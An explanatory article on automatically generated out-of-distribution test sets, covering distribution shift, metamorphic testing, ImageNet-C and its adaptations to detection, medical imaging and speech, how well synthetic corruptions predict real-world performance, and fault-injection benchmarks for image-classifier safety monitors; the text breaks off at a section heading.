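# Automatically generated out-of-distribution test sets and whether they carry over to new application domains

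## What these test sets are and what it means for them to transfer

Developers usually test a machine-learning model on the same kind of data it learned from. They set aside a random part of a dataset, train the model on the rest, and count its mistakes on the part it hasn't seen. Dividing data into a training part and a test part this way is called a *split*. A random split gives a good estimate of how the model will perform in use if the data stays similar, but often it doesn't. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a recommender system that learns from users in the United States and then has to serve other countries, where people have different preferences. An *out-of-distribution (OOD) test set* consists of items that differ from the model's training data, and is used to find out how a change in conditions would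 affect the model before that change happens.

People can build such a set by hand, for instance by taking new photographs, or they can use a *generator*, a program or model that produces the test set by altering, dividing or creating data. They may then want to reuse a generator from one *application domain* (a field of use, such as road scenes, drug discovery or customer service) in another. Whether this works depends on how much labour the move takes and whether the scores in the new domain are meaningful. A generator that takes little labour to move can still produce meaningless scores.

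### Three forms of distribution shift

Let X be an input and Y its correct answer, or *label*. P_train(X, Y) is the probability of each combination of input and label in the training data, and P_test(X, Y) is the same for the data the model receives later. *Distribution shift* means that P_train(X, Y) ≠ P_test(X, Y). Because this definition compares two distributions, data is out-of-distribution (OOD) only relative to a particular training set, and the term is only as informative as the description of that training set. For example, a photograph of a foggy street is OOD for a model trained on clear days but not for one trained on many foggy scenes.

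The joint distribution P(X, Y) can be factored in two ways, as P(X) × P(Y | X) or as P(Y) × P(X | Y), where the bar means "given". The three standard forms of shift differ in which factor changes. For a spam filter, X is an email and Y is its label, spam or wanted.

- *Covariate shift*: P(X) changes and P(Y | X) stays the same. The owner of the mailbox takes a job in a hospital and her mail fills up with medical vocabulary. Any particular message is as likely to be spam as it ever was, but the mix of messages is new.
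- *Label shift*: P(Y) changes and P(X | Y) stays the same. Her address leaks, and spam goes from a fifth of her mail to four fifths. Spam still looks like spam, and wanted mail like wanted mail.
- *Concept shift*: P(Y | X) changes. She takes up running, and the shoe adverts she used to throw away are now mail she wants. An identical message has a different right answer.

Real changes tend to mix these types of shift. In *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) mention models that predict electricity demand from past use and weather but fail as the climate changes and households adopt renewable energy. According to Yu and colleagues, covariate shift dominates in images and text, while concept shift is common in tables of records, often because nobody collected a relevant variable. This will cause problems for generators that work by altering data.

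The terms are not quite settled. Many researchers use *semantic shift* to describe the appearance of a class that the training data never contained. Tamang and colleagues treat it as a change in P(Y | X), whereas *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on detecting unfamiliar images, defines it in terms of P(Y).

### Answering correctly and noticing the unfamiliar

An OOD test set can measure two different things, depending on whether its items belong to classes the model knows. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) uses the example of a classifier that knows only cats and dogs. A cartoon of a dog has a right answer, "dog", so a test made of such images measures *OOD generalisation*, whether the model still answers correctly. An airplane fits neither class, so the model can at best recognise that the image is foreign, and a test made of airplanes measures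 *OOD detection*.

The two uses can score the same item in opposite ways. Under the convention in *COOkeD*, a familiar class in an unfamiliar style counts as in-distribution for a detector, because the classifier should be able to handle it. Flagging the cartoon dog therefore counts as an error. Generalisation tests mostly report accuracy, while detection tests mostly report AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random unfamiliar item a higher "unfamiliarity" score than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5. When Li and colleagues trained a small image network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs, a standard detector based on distances between learned features scored 0.537. The network had learned to tell cats from trucks, which doesn't require features that separate cats from dogs.

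### The four parts of a test

Suppose a team wants to know whether the vision system of a car works in snow. Somebody has to settle four things:

1. The *condition* to vary. By hand, an engineer who knows the roads decides that snow is worth testing and that, say, a new brand of lamp post isn't.
2. The *inputs*. Someone waits for snow and drives around with a camera.
3. The *oracle*, meaning whatever decides the right answer for each item. Here it is a group of annotators who mark every car and pedestrian. Elsewhere it may be a laboratory measurement, a label inherited from older data, or another model acting as judge.
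4. The *soundness check*. A reviewer throws out pictures that are mislabelled, or so white that nobody could say what is in them.

The fourth part is the easiest to forget, but the meaning of the score depends on it. A ten-point drop in accuracy may come from a weak model or from bad items. To guard against bad items, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) used sets of unmodified photographs that people had thoroughly reviewed. It also cited an experiment in which humans did about equally well on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and on a later re-creation of its test set. Models did worse on the re-creation, and the human results make bad items a very unlikely reason.

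### Three ways to generate one

A generator can alter existing data. ImageNet-C, for example, applies formulas for noise, blur and fog to ordinary photographs. The new pictures take almost no effort to produce, and each keeps the label of the original.

An automatic method can create a test set by dividing existing data in a new way. DrugOOD divides records of drug experiments so that the test part differs systematically from the training part. Splitting house prices by the age of the house, or taxi trips by state, works on the same principle. Every item is real and keeps its measured answer, but the test can contain only conditions that someone has already recorded. *Data-centric Artificial Intelligence* (Zha, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) adds that deliberately biased sampling from existing data can produce covariate shift or label shift, whereas changing inputs and labels together usually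 takes a learned method.

It can also create new data. Bloom has a language model write test scenarios from a description of a behaviour. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (Yoon, Choi and colleagues, 2022) uses an image-generating model to search for plausible out-of-distribution images that a detector would most confidently mistake for in-distribution ones. Created data can cover conditions missing from any existing dataset, but it doesn't inherit answers from existing data, so the hard part is determining the correct answer for each item (the oracle).

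There are good reasons to generate test sets automatically. A team that wants real images of snow has to wait for winter and then pay annotators. For AI agents that work on long tasks, *EvalBuilder* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single evaluation run can cost up to tens of thousands of dollars, not counting the experts who design the tasks. Fixed tests also become less useful over time. *BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes how models eventually score near the maximum and how test items leak into training data, so that a good score may reflect memorization. A generator can supply fresh items for each new model. Generated tests are also easier to reproduce, because two laboratories that run the same program with the same settings get the same test. Unlike a photographer, a generator can also add fog to a scene without changing the street.

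### When labels come free

A photograph of a dog rotated by 20 degrees is still a photograph of a dog, so the altered image doesn't need a new label. Software engineers use a general version of this idea, called *metamorphic testing*, which dates from 1998. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) explains it as a rule that if the inputs are related in a given way, the outputs must be related in a corresponding way. For example, the squares of 37.2 and −37.2 must be equal, and a test can check this without knowing the correct value. For language models, one rule is that paraphrasing a question should not change the answer, and another is that swapping the two parties in a one-sided relation should flip it. A person writes the rule once, and a program can then apply it to a million inputs without human labels.

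A 6 turned upside down is a 9, but it inherits the label "6", so the test counts a correct reading as an error. *A Survey of Automated Data Augmentation Algorithms for Deep Learning-based Image Classification* (2022) reports that rotations of 1 to 30 degrees suit most image tasks, and warns against large ones where pictures contain digits or text. *Meta Pseudo Labels* (2020), which is about training data and not tests, includes rotation and sideways shifts among its automatic alterations for general photographs. For house numbers, the researchers removed rotation because it can confuse a 6 with a 9, and sideways shifts because an 8 pushed half out of the frame looks like a 3. The code stayed the same, but someone who knew about digits had to write a different short list of permitted alterations.

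Automatically generated tests are less reliable for language than for digits, because small changes to a text can alter its meaning. Terragni and colleagues collected 191 rules from the research literature, implemented 36 of them and ran about 560,000 tests on three language models. On average, the models broke the rules 18% of the time. The team examined 937 of these violations by hand and found that only about 62% were real faults. In the rest, a misspelling or paraphrase had changed the meaning, or two different answers were both acceptable.

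Tabular data is even harder. Yu and colleagues point out that it is difficult to be sure a record's outcome would stay the same after its inputs are changed. For example, if the income on a loan application is doubled, nobody knows whether that applicant would have repaid.

Bad items also distort results more as models improve. Imagine 1,000 altered items, of which 50 are broken and count as failures for every model. A weak model that fails on 300 of the 950 sound items produces 350 failures, and 14% of them are spurious. A strong model that fails on 10 sound items produces 60 failures, and 83% are spurious. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) cites an earlier experiment that found something similar with real generators: inputs that made a system misbehave were more likely to be invalid if the system was good. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for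 Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) therefore counts first how many generated pictures fool the classifier, then how many of these pictures human assessors accept as possible, and finally how many of the accepted ones still deserve their original label.

### What every generator has to assume

No generator can produce a suitable OOD test from a training set without human judgement. The training data determine the right answers only in the region they cover. Outside it, one can always describe two worlds in which every training example has the same label but a new item has different labels. For example, if all the training digits are upright, an upside-down 6 might still be a 6 (perhaps the digits are on dice, with a line underneath) or it might be a 9. The upright digits can't settle which is right, so the choice has to come from a person, or from a program or model to which people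 have already given that knowledge. Every generator therefore relies on assumptions, stated or not, about which properties may change and which ones determine the answer.

A toy case that Yu and colleagues repeat from earlier work shows the assumption at its barest, because its authors wrote the world themselves. They generate three numbers:

- cause = random noise with variance E²
- Y = cause + random noise with variance E²
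- trace = Y + random noise with variance 1

The task is to predict Y from the other two variables, and E stands for the environment. When E = 1 in training, the best linear predictor puts half its weight on the cause and half on the trace. Its mean squared error is 0.5, against 1.0 for a predictor that uses the cause alone. When E = 0.1 in testing, the mixed predictor does worse, with an error of about 0.25 against 0.01 for the cause-only predictor. This is a neat OOD test with perfect labels, but it works because the link from cause to Y was set to hold in every environment, which nobody can do in a real hospital or bank.

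The other methods involve the same decision, though less visibly. Splitting drug records by molecular structure assumes that structure is the kind of novelty that matters, and a test set built by asking a language model for "realistic customer complaints" depends on what that model has learned about customers. The strength of an alteration is also a choice. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) used level three of five for its simulated weather because level one was too weak and level five too strong. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues that any test score supports a conclusion about future performance only together with assumptions that connect the two. Anyone moving a generator to a new domain has to ask whether those assumptions still hold there.

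### Portability and predictive validity

*Portability* is how little manual work a generator needs before it runs in a new application domain. *Predictive validity* is how well scores on the generated test predict scores under real distribution shift. The program that rotates pictures is highly portable, since it can turn house numbers upside down without code changes, but the resulting scores have no predictive validity.

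Zheng and colleagues built a more serious example of portability, although their system generates ordinary tests rather than OOD ones. It condenses an existing test into a "domain card", a summary of topics, terms and constraints, and language models then write new questions from the card. By swapping cards, the team covered computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's beliefs. Of 16,669 generated items, 14,893 remained after filtering for ambiguity, wrong answer keys and similar defects, and two human raters checked a sample of about 150. The method still depends on human labour, because people wrote the tests from which the cards were made. The work also doesn't show how a model would perform on a hospital's wards.

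*RehearsalBench* (Siddiqui and Perera, 2026) has the opposite profile. Siddiqui and Perera, one of whom works at a company called Afterflow, built a simulator of bank call centres from historical call records and checked it against later records and a second bank. They then had ten language models forecast the effects of changes such as extra staff or an AI voice agent. Taking this simulator to another industry would require new records and new assumptions about every intervention. But they tested predictive validity directly, which few do, by giving the same models 33 real organisational changes to forecast. The models' rankings on the simulated and real changes matched closely, though ten models are few, and Siddiqui and Perera suspect that part of the match reflects how well each model judges its own uncertainty.

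### Agreement across models

Researchers usually measure predictive validity by running a set of models on both the generated test and a real one and checking whether the scores agree. The example below uses invented figures to show what "agree" means.

| Model | Generated test (% correct) | Rank | Real change (% correct) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82 | 1 | 64 | 1 |
| B | 78 | 2 | 55 | 2 |
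| C | 75 | 3 | 41 | 3 |
| D | 71 | 4 | 38 | 4 |

*Spearman correlation* compares only the ranks. Without ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. Here every d is zero, so the correlation is 1. *Pearson correlation* uses the scores themselves and measures how closely the points lie to a straight line. It equals Σ(x − mean x)(y − mean y) / √(Σ(x − mean x)² × Σ(y − mean y)²), which here is 0.96. Both correlations range from −1 to 1.

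A buyer can rely on this generated test to pick the best of the four models, but not to check whether a model gets at least 70% correct, because all four reach 70% on the generated test and none does in reality. The generated test's scores are 27 points too high on average, and they show a gap of 11 points between the best and worst models when the real gap is 26. Neither correlation reflects these errors, because adding a constant to every score or shrinking all the differences by the same factor leaves both correlations unchanged. The number of models also matters when interpreting the correlations. With four models, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the Spearman correlation from 1 to 0.8, and a random ranking has a 1 in 24 chance of being perfect.

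A substitute test can also approximate models' scores closely but rank the models badly. Zhu and colleagues had language models build ten cheap substitutes for two expensive programming tests and compared ten models on each. The substitute with the smallest average error, three percentage points, put only 43% of model pairs in the right order, which is worse than chance. The one with the highest Spearman correlation, 0.588, overstated scores by 22 points.

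The results for real weather are better but uneven. Agnihotri and colleagues took models trained on clear road scenes and compared their scores on simulated damage to the image with their scores on photographs from actual bad conditions. The Pearson correlation was 0.759 for the average over all 15 kinds of damage and 0.867 for snow alone, but only 0.349 for fog and 0.270 for changed brightness against real night scenes. The correlation for snow was high even though the simulated snow doesn't look much like snow, so *realism*, how closely generated items resemble what the model will meet in use, is evidently different from predictive validity. *Coverage*, how much of the range of conditions met in use the test includes, is different too. A set of perfect snow pictures leaves out rain, and Zha and colleagues warn that generative models sometimes produce many near-copies of a few items. Clean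 items don't guarantee predictive validity either. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) ran 23 language models on four tests of common sense and on repaired versions of them, and the repairs did not improve how well the tests predicted performance on eight related tasks.

Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, which complicates all these correlations. Among 78 standard image models, Taori and colleagues found that plain accuracy on the ordinary ImageNet test predicted accuracy on four sets of differently collected photographs, with r² (the square of the Pearson correlation) ranging from 0.83 to 1.00. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) examined the pattern with about 3,000 trained models, though Yu and colleagues note that it does not hold for every kind of shift. Where it does hold, a generated test can correlate strongly with real performance and still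 add nothing to the ordinary test. Agnihotri and colleagues correlated the scores themselves, so part of their 0.759 may come from some models being better at road scenes in any weather.

Taori and colleagues therefore measure *effective robustness*, which is a model's accuracy under shift minus the accuracy expected from its ordinary score. By this stricter measure, across 204 models, success on artificially altered images was at most a weak guide to success on the real shifts they tested. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) reported a more hopeful result in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, using four new real-world datasets. They found that improvements on artificial tests could carry over to real changes. Some methods consistently helped when texture and fine image detail had changed, but not when the photographs came from a different part of the world.

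## Image corruptions produced by formula

The artificially altered images behind both of these results came largely from ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, made this test set by running the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet through 15 formulas, each of which damages a picture in a different way:

- *Noise*: Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise
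- *Blur*: defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom
- *Weather*: snow, frost, fog, brightness
- *Digital*: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression

Some formulas are simple. Gaussian noise, for example, adds a random number to every pixel, with larger numbers at higher severities. Others imitate weather. The fog formula draws a new random cloud for each image, and the frost formula lays a half-transparent picture of frost over the photograph. Each of the 15 formulas has five severities, so each photograph appears in 75 damaged versions. The set contains 3.75 million images, all with their original labels.

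Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train models on these 15 corruptions. If a model has trained on simulated fog, for example, fog is no longer out-of-distribution, and a good score on it is weak evidence that the model can handle corruptions it wasn't trained on. They supplied four other corruptions for tuning: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and changed colour saturation.

### The corruption error

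Some corruptions are harder than others. Fog hides an object more than a change in brightness does, so a plain average of error rates would mostly reflect the hardest corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet, an image network from 2012. For each corruption, the *corruption error* (CE) is

CE = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅ for the model) / (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅ for AlexNet)

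where Eₛ is the share of images the model gets wrong at severity s. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

According to figures that Hendrycks and colleagues published later, ResNet-50, a widely used image network, gets 61% of images with defocus blur wrong on average over the five severities, and its CE is 75. The CE is ResNet-50's error as a percentage of AlexNet's, so AlexNet's average error must be about 81% (61 / 81 ≈ 0.75). The average of all 15 CEs is the *mean corruption error*, or mCE, which is 76.7 for ResNet-50.

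ResNet-50 is also much better than AlexNet on undamaged images, with an error of 23.9% against 43.5%. Defocus blur adds about 37 points to each network's error. Hendrycks and Dietterich also computed a relative version of the CE, which subtracts the clean error from every term in the formula. Averaged over the 15 corruptions, ResNet-50 scores 105.0 on it, slightly worse than AlexNet. They concluded that robustness to corruption had barely changed between the two networks, and that ResNet-50's better mCE came mostly from better accuracy in general.

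The mCE also gives every corruption the same weight, whereas Hendrycks and Dietterich's formal definition of corruption robustness weights each one by how often it occurs in the real world. Nobody knows those frequencies for photographs in general, so the benchmark counts frosted glass as much as JPEG compression. Somebody could estimate them for a particular camera on a particular road, and weighting the corruptions accordingly might change the ranking of models.

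### Choices made by hand

People choose the formulas that a program uses to corrupt the images, and they have many to choose from. *MNIST-C* (2019), which corrupts images of handwritten digits, started with 31 candidate corruptions from earlier research and selected 15 after studying how models behaved under them. One of the 15 inverts the colours along a vertical stripe, and another replaces the digit with a drawing of its edges. The paper released the code for all 31 and invited others to pick a different subset.

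People also set the severity levels, which are only labels for numbers in the code. Nothing links "fog, level 3" to how far a driver can see. Measuring how much the pixels change doesn't provide a common scale either. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) found that a model tended to do slightly better on the corruptions that changed the pixels more (r = 0.45). Fog alters the whole image but leaves shapes intact, while impulse noise alters only a few pixels but greatly reduces accuracy.

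*CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in crowds, sets its severity levels less arbitrarily. It compares photographs of real rain and snow with clear ones and selects two measurable features for each kind of weather that distinguish it from clear conditions. Every level of simulated rain or snow must then fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the real weather on those features. This seems clearly better than guessing, but it requires labelled photographs of real bad weather, which the formulas were supposed to make unnecessary.

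### Road scenes and everyday objects

Michaelis and colleagues applied the same 15 corruptions, with the same formulas and five severities, to object detection, where a model draws a box around each object and names it. They used PASCAL VOC and COCO, which show everyday objects, and Cityscapes, which shows streets. The boxes from the original images still apply because the corruptions hardly move anything, though elastic stretching shifts outlines slightly.

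The changes were mostly engineering and required no knowledge of roads. The team rewrote the formulas to accept images of any size and replaced the error rate with average precision, the standard detection score. They also dropped the AlexNet baseline and reported two numbers, the mean score on corrupted images and that score as a percentage of the clean one. They released the code as a highly portable package that installs with one command.

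The same settings do very different amounts of harm in different datasets, however. Michaelis and colleagues tested the same type of detector, Faster R-CNN, on all three:

| Dataset | Clean score | Score on damaged images | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | 80.5 | 48.6 | 60% |
| COCO | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50% |
| Cityscapes | 36.4 | 12.2 | 33% |

Cityscapes contains many small objects. A blur that only softens the outline of a sofa can erase a distant pedestrian, so the same severity level isn't equally severe for indoor and street images, even though the code is identical.

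### Medical images

Medical researchers have adapted the method in a simple way and a careful way. The simple way is to apply the general formulas to scans. *Assessing VLM Reliability for Medical Image Quality Evaluation Under Corruption and Bias* (2026) used MediMeta-C, which applies seven standard corruptions, such as Gaussian noise and pixelation, to microscope images, mammograms, chest X-rays and two kinds of eye scan. One of the seven is zoom blur, which imitates a camera moving quickly towards its subject and seems unlikely to occur in a chest X-ray.

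*MedMNIST-C* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2024) covers 12 medical datasets from nine kinds of imaging and chooses corruptions for each based on problems reported in the medical literature. Only JPEG compression, pixelation and reduced contrast apply to all 12, and it drops snow, frost and fog. Slides of tissue and blood get stain deposits and air bubbles. Photographs of skin get the black corners that a dermatoscope (a skin magnifier) leaves and the characters that some cameras print on the picture. Retina photographs are darkened but never brightened, while X-rays can also become too bright. The parameters behind the severity levels also differ between datasets. *RobustMedSAM* (2026) tests on a collection that similarly uses different types of noise for magnetic resonance scans, ultrasound and X-rays, because the machines produce different noise.

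Di Salvo and colleagues kept ImageNet-C's scoring almost unchanged for MedMNIST-C. They used five severities and divided by AlexNet's errors, but they averaged the error over classes so that a rare disease would count as much as a common finding. The ranking of models changed, though. ResNet-50 scores 76.7 on ImageNet-C, which is better than AlexNet's 100, but it scores 131.5 on MedMNIST-C, partly because it was also a little worse than AlexNet on the clean medical images. Di Salvo and colleagues suspect that the size of the training sets matters, since the smallest has only 546 images. A hospital that chose its network by the ImageNet-C ranking could therefore have chosen a poor one.

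The same experiments show why Hendrycks and Dietterich did not want anyone to train on the test's own corruptions. When Di Salvo and colleagues trained a network on the corruptions it would later be tested on, its average AUROC (on a scale of 0 to 100) rose by 9.2 points. When they tested it only on categories of corruption left out of training, the gain was 4.0 points, hardly more than the 3.9 from a general-purpose method.

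All of these scores come from simulated damage. Di Salvo and colleagues did not compare them with scores on scans with real defects, so they did not show that the specialists' work, which made the test more realistic, also made it better at predicting performance on such scans.

### Speech

*Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to speech recognition. Fog and frost don't apply to audio, so the researchers assembled a new list of 114 perturbations. Their program takes clean recordings of audiobooks and TED talks and mixes in recorded background noise at four levels, adds echo or the acoustics of a particular room, or changes the pitch and speed. Each altered recording keeps the transcript of the original. The score is the *word error rate*, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript.

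Shah and colleagues also corrected for difficulty, but without AlexNet. They divided by the loss of sound quality, as estimated by two programs that predict how human listeners would rate a recording. The difficulty of a condition therefore no longer depends on the quirks of one old model, but someone must first collect many human ratings of sound quality.

The benchmark uses real recordings for accents and for conversation at dinner parties and meetings, because such speech is difficult to simulate. Canary, a speech model from Nvidia, performed reasonably well on Spanish speech with simulated damage, but its word error rate rose by 205 percentage points on real accented Spanish. (The rate can exceed 100% because a model can insert words that nobody said.) The generated tests alone would not have revealed this failure.

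The perturbations themselves will run on a recording in any language. Accents need new recordings each time.

### Real photographs and the dispute over ImageNet-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich expected better results on ImageNet-C to indicate general gains in robustness. Michaelis and colleagues checked whether gains on corrupted images carried over to real driving conditions. Adding stylised copies of the training images, repainted with the textures of random paintings, had raised their detector's score on corrupted Cityscapes images from 12.2 to 17.2. They then trained detectors on clear-weather or daytime photographs from another driving dataset, BDD100k, and tested them on real snow and night scenes. The stylised copies raised the score from 23.6 to 24.2 in snow and from 21.5 to 22.5 at night.

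Michaelis and colleagues took the gains in real conditions as evidence of a connection with gains on generated corruptions, but the relative gain fell from 41% on generated corruptions to 3% in snow and 5% at night. A detector trained only on stylised images beat the standard one on the corrupted Cityscapes images, 14.7 to 12.2, but lost to it on BDD100k, 18.7 to 23.6 in snow and 16.8 to 21.5 at night. The results for real rain are weak evidence either way, because many of the "rainy" photographs show only a wet road.

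Taori and colleagues then made the comparison on a much larger scale, using effective robustness to remove the influence of ordinary accuracy. They tested whether models with special training or extra data that did better on corrupted images than their ordinary accuracy predicted also did so on ImageNetV2, the re-creation of ImageNet's test set. The Pearson correlation was 0.24, so robustness to corruptions accounted for about 6% of the variation in robustness on ImageNetV2. They also checked each artificial change separately and found none that consistently predicted robustness to real shifts. Brightness and Gaussian blur were better predictors than most, but training a model on either did not make it much more robust to the newly collected datasets.

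Hendrycks and colleagues replied with a more direct test, comparing 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr with the four blur formulas in ImageNet-C. The two rankings of ten models were very similar, and the published figures give a Spearman correlation of about 0.94. Nine of the models were variants of ResNet-50, though, so the rankings may agree less for a more varied group. The size of the improvements from training carried over less well. Their best training recipe, which combines two ways of distorting the training images, cut ResNet-50's error from 65% to 45% on simulated blur but only from 58.7% to 51.7% on real blur, about a third as much.

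The recipe also helped with changes of texture. On a set of paintings, toys, embroidery and other renditions of familiar objects, it lowered the error from 63.9% to 53.2%. Hendrycks and colleagues also tested a change of geography. They trained networks to recognise types of shop from street photographs taken in North America, and the error doubled from 27.2% to 56.7% on photographs from France. DeepAugment, which is one half of the recipe, improves ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 60.4, but it raised the error on French shops slightly, to 59.1%. French shopfronts and buildings look different from North American ones, and a network doesn't learn what they look like by becoming resistant to noise and blur.

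The two teams disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In a later version of their paper, Taori and colleagues credited the same recipe with 11.2 points of effective robustness on the artistic renditions. Their low correlation came from ImageNetV2, whose photographs are meant to resemble those in ImageNet, so a model that tolerates noise has no obvious advantage on them. The corruption formulas seem informative when the real change also removes texture or fine detail, but of little use when the content of the scene changes.

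Relying on synthetic corruptions alone can mislead research on other questions too. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten methods for estimating a model's accuracy on new data without labels, using 1,444 models and 29 datasets. Most of the methods did well on synthetic corruptions but generally failed on natural shifts. Earlier studies had mostly used corruption datasets, which made the methods look better than they were.

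### Simulated and real bad weather

Corruptions produced by formula ought to carry over well to road weather, because some of the formulas imitate the conditions that matter there. Agnihotri and colleagues studied semantic segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel as road, car, person and so on. They took models trained on Cityscapes and tested them on corrupted Cityscapes images and on ACDC, a set of photographs of similar streets in fog, rain and snow and at night. The score for each class is the area where the prediction and the correct answer overlap, divided by the total area they cover together.

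| Simulated damage | Real condition | Pearson correlation | Variation accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 | 58% |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 75% |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 46% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | 12% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | 7% |

Agnihotri and colleagues concluded from the first row that synthetic corruptions are a reliable substitute for real ones, so researchers don't need to photograph such conditions. This would mean a team could choose its model using generated images alone, but the figures don't support so strong a conclusion.

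The lower rows are the most obvious problem. The frost formula predicted performance in real fog far better than the fog formula did, although the names suggest the opposite. The brightness formula is an odd stand-in for night because it makes photographs lighter and adds no headlights or street lamps. Agnihotri and colleagues could tell which formulas were good substitutes only because photographs of real fog and darkness already existed. A team that moves to a new condition, such as dust storms, would have no way of knowing whether its formula behaves like the snow formula or the fog formula.

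General model quality may also explain much of the 0.759, since the models range from U-Net, which dates from 2015, to InternImage from 2023. The usual way to check is a partial correlation, which removes the influence of a third variable, here the score on clear images:

r(partial) = (r_SR − r_CS × r_CR) / √((1 − r_CS²)(1 − r_CR²))

S is the simulated score, R the real one and C the clear one. Agnihotri and colleagues did not report this calculation, but invented values show how much the result depends on the clear score's correlation with the other two. If that correlation were 0.5 with each, controlling for the clear score would lower the correlation between the simulated and real scores from 0.759 to 0.68. If it were 0.85 with each, the correlation between the simulated and real scores would fall to 0.13, and the simulated weather would add almost nothing to the ordinary test.

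They also used only one of the five severities, though they acknowledge that others would be worth testing, and only one kind of scene, mostly from German cities. A correlation can't show whether a particular model is good enough to drive in snow.

Later work on other tasks has given mixed results. *Towards Robust Semantic Correspondence* (2025) studied models that find matching points on two pictures of similar objects. The training method that did best on synthetic corruptions also did best on naturally degraded photographs, although it beat the baseline there by less than two points (64.54 to 62.75). *Failure or Drift?* (2026) examined the same question for systems that work out a camera's path from its video. It argues that this is a harder case than segmentation because one bad frame can throw off the estimated path and map from then on. It therefore compares when the systems fail and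 how they rank, without assuming that the size of the errors will match.

*GRAPE-Bench* (2026) provides the clearest evidence against relying on simulated weather. It has models answer multiple-choice questions about damaged videos, using 12 simulated corruptions at three levels and 572 real videos. Gemma 4-31B outscored Cosmos-Reason2-32B by 3.4 to 7.0 points in all four simulated driving conditions, but trailed it by 5.2 to 7.4 points in the four corresponding real ones. InternVL3.5-38B also outscored Cosmos in all the simulated conditions and trailed it in all the real ones. Someone choosing a model for a car from the simulated results would therefore have rejected Cosmos, which was the best of the three in real conditions.

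Severity also affected which model did better. In all four simulated driving conditions, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next beat Qwen3.6-27B at the mildest level but did worse at the other two, so a test at a single level could have favoured either model. The five sizes of Qwen 3.5, however, ranked in the same order on simulated and real videos, with the largest best on both, as expected if general quality drives much of the agreement. A test on all five would show a perfect rank correlation, even though models of similar strength, which are the ones a buyer has to choose between, can switch ranks.

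Differences in training data complicate applying this to the segmentation result. Agnihotri and colleagues trained every model on the same clear street scenes, whereas the models in *GRAPE-Bench* come from different developers and were trained on different data. Some may have been trained on plenty of real snow and fog, so the real videos may not be equally out-of-distribution for all of them. But most people who choose a model today are also choosing among models with different training data.

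A formula can be checked against real images without a huge collection of them. The Flickr set had only 1,000 blurry photographs, so each error rate has a margin of about three percentage points either way. That is precise enough to distinguish a model at 58.7% from one at 51.7%, but not to rank three others at 54.2%, 54.3% and 54.4%.

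## Injected faults for testing safety monitors

Developers can also use corrupted images to test a *safety monitor*, a program that runs alongside a classifier and raises an alarm when an image or the classifier's answer looks unreliable. In the simplest design, the system responds to an alarm by discarding the answer and doing something safer, such as braking. A test needs both images that call for an alarm and images that don't, because a monitor that always raises an alarm is as useless as one that never does.

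Some monitors don't depend on machine learning. A distance sensor can show whether a car has room to stop, whatever the camera system reports. But cars have no second instrument for reading traffic signs, so researchers build monitors from the classifier's own training data and have them flag inputs that differ from it. *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues, 2021) presents a framework for testing such monitors.

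### The framework

The framework adapts *fault injection*, an engineering practice in which testers deliberately cause faults in a system to find out whether its safeguards work. An established scheme for this, FARM, has four parts:

- *Faults*: what goes wrong. Here these are OOD images, and the *fault template* holds the rules for generating them.
- *Activations*: the normal work that the system does during the test. Here these are familiar images, from the same distribution as the training data.
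- *Readouts*: what the testers record. For each image, they log the correct label, the classifier's answer, whether the monitor raised an alarm, and whether that helped.
- *Metrics*: the scores they calculate from the readouts.

The fault template covers five categories of OOD data. Novel classes come from a second dataset. Distributional shifts (such as snow, fog or rotation) and noise come from formulas like those in ImageNet-C. Anomalies are severe sensor failures that destroy the image content, for example by turning the image black. Adversarial inputs contain tiny changes calculated to fool the classifier.

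A program mixes familiar and OOD images into a randomly ordered stream. The classifier labels each image, the monitor checks it, and an alarm cancels the label. As with ImageNet-C, the classifier may not be trained on the test images, and here the monitor may not be either.

Ferreira and colleagues then score every alarm twice, once for whether the image was OOD and once for whether the alarm prevented an error:

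| Image | Classifier's answer | Alarm scored as OOD detection | Alarm scored as error prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Right | False alarm | False alarm |
| Familiar | Wrong | False alarm | Success |
| OOD | Right | Success | False alarm |
| OOD | Wrong | Success | Success |

Novel classes are an exception. The classifier has no correct answer to give, so an alarm always counts as a success.

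### Three monitors on 79 test sets

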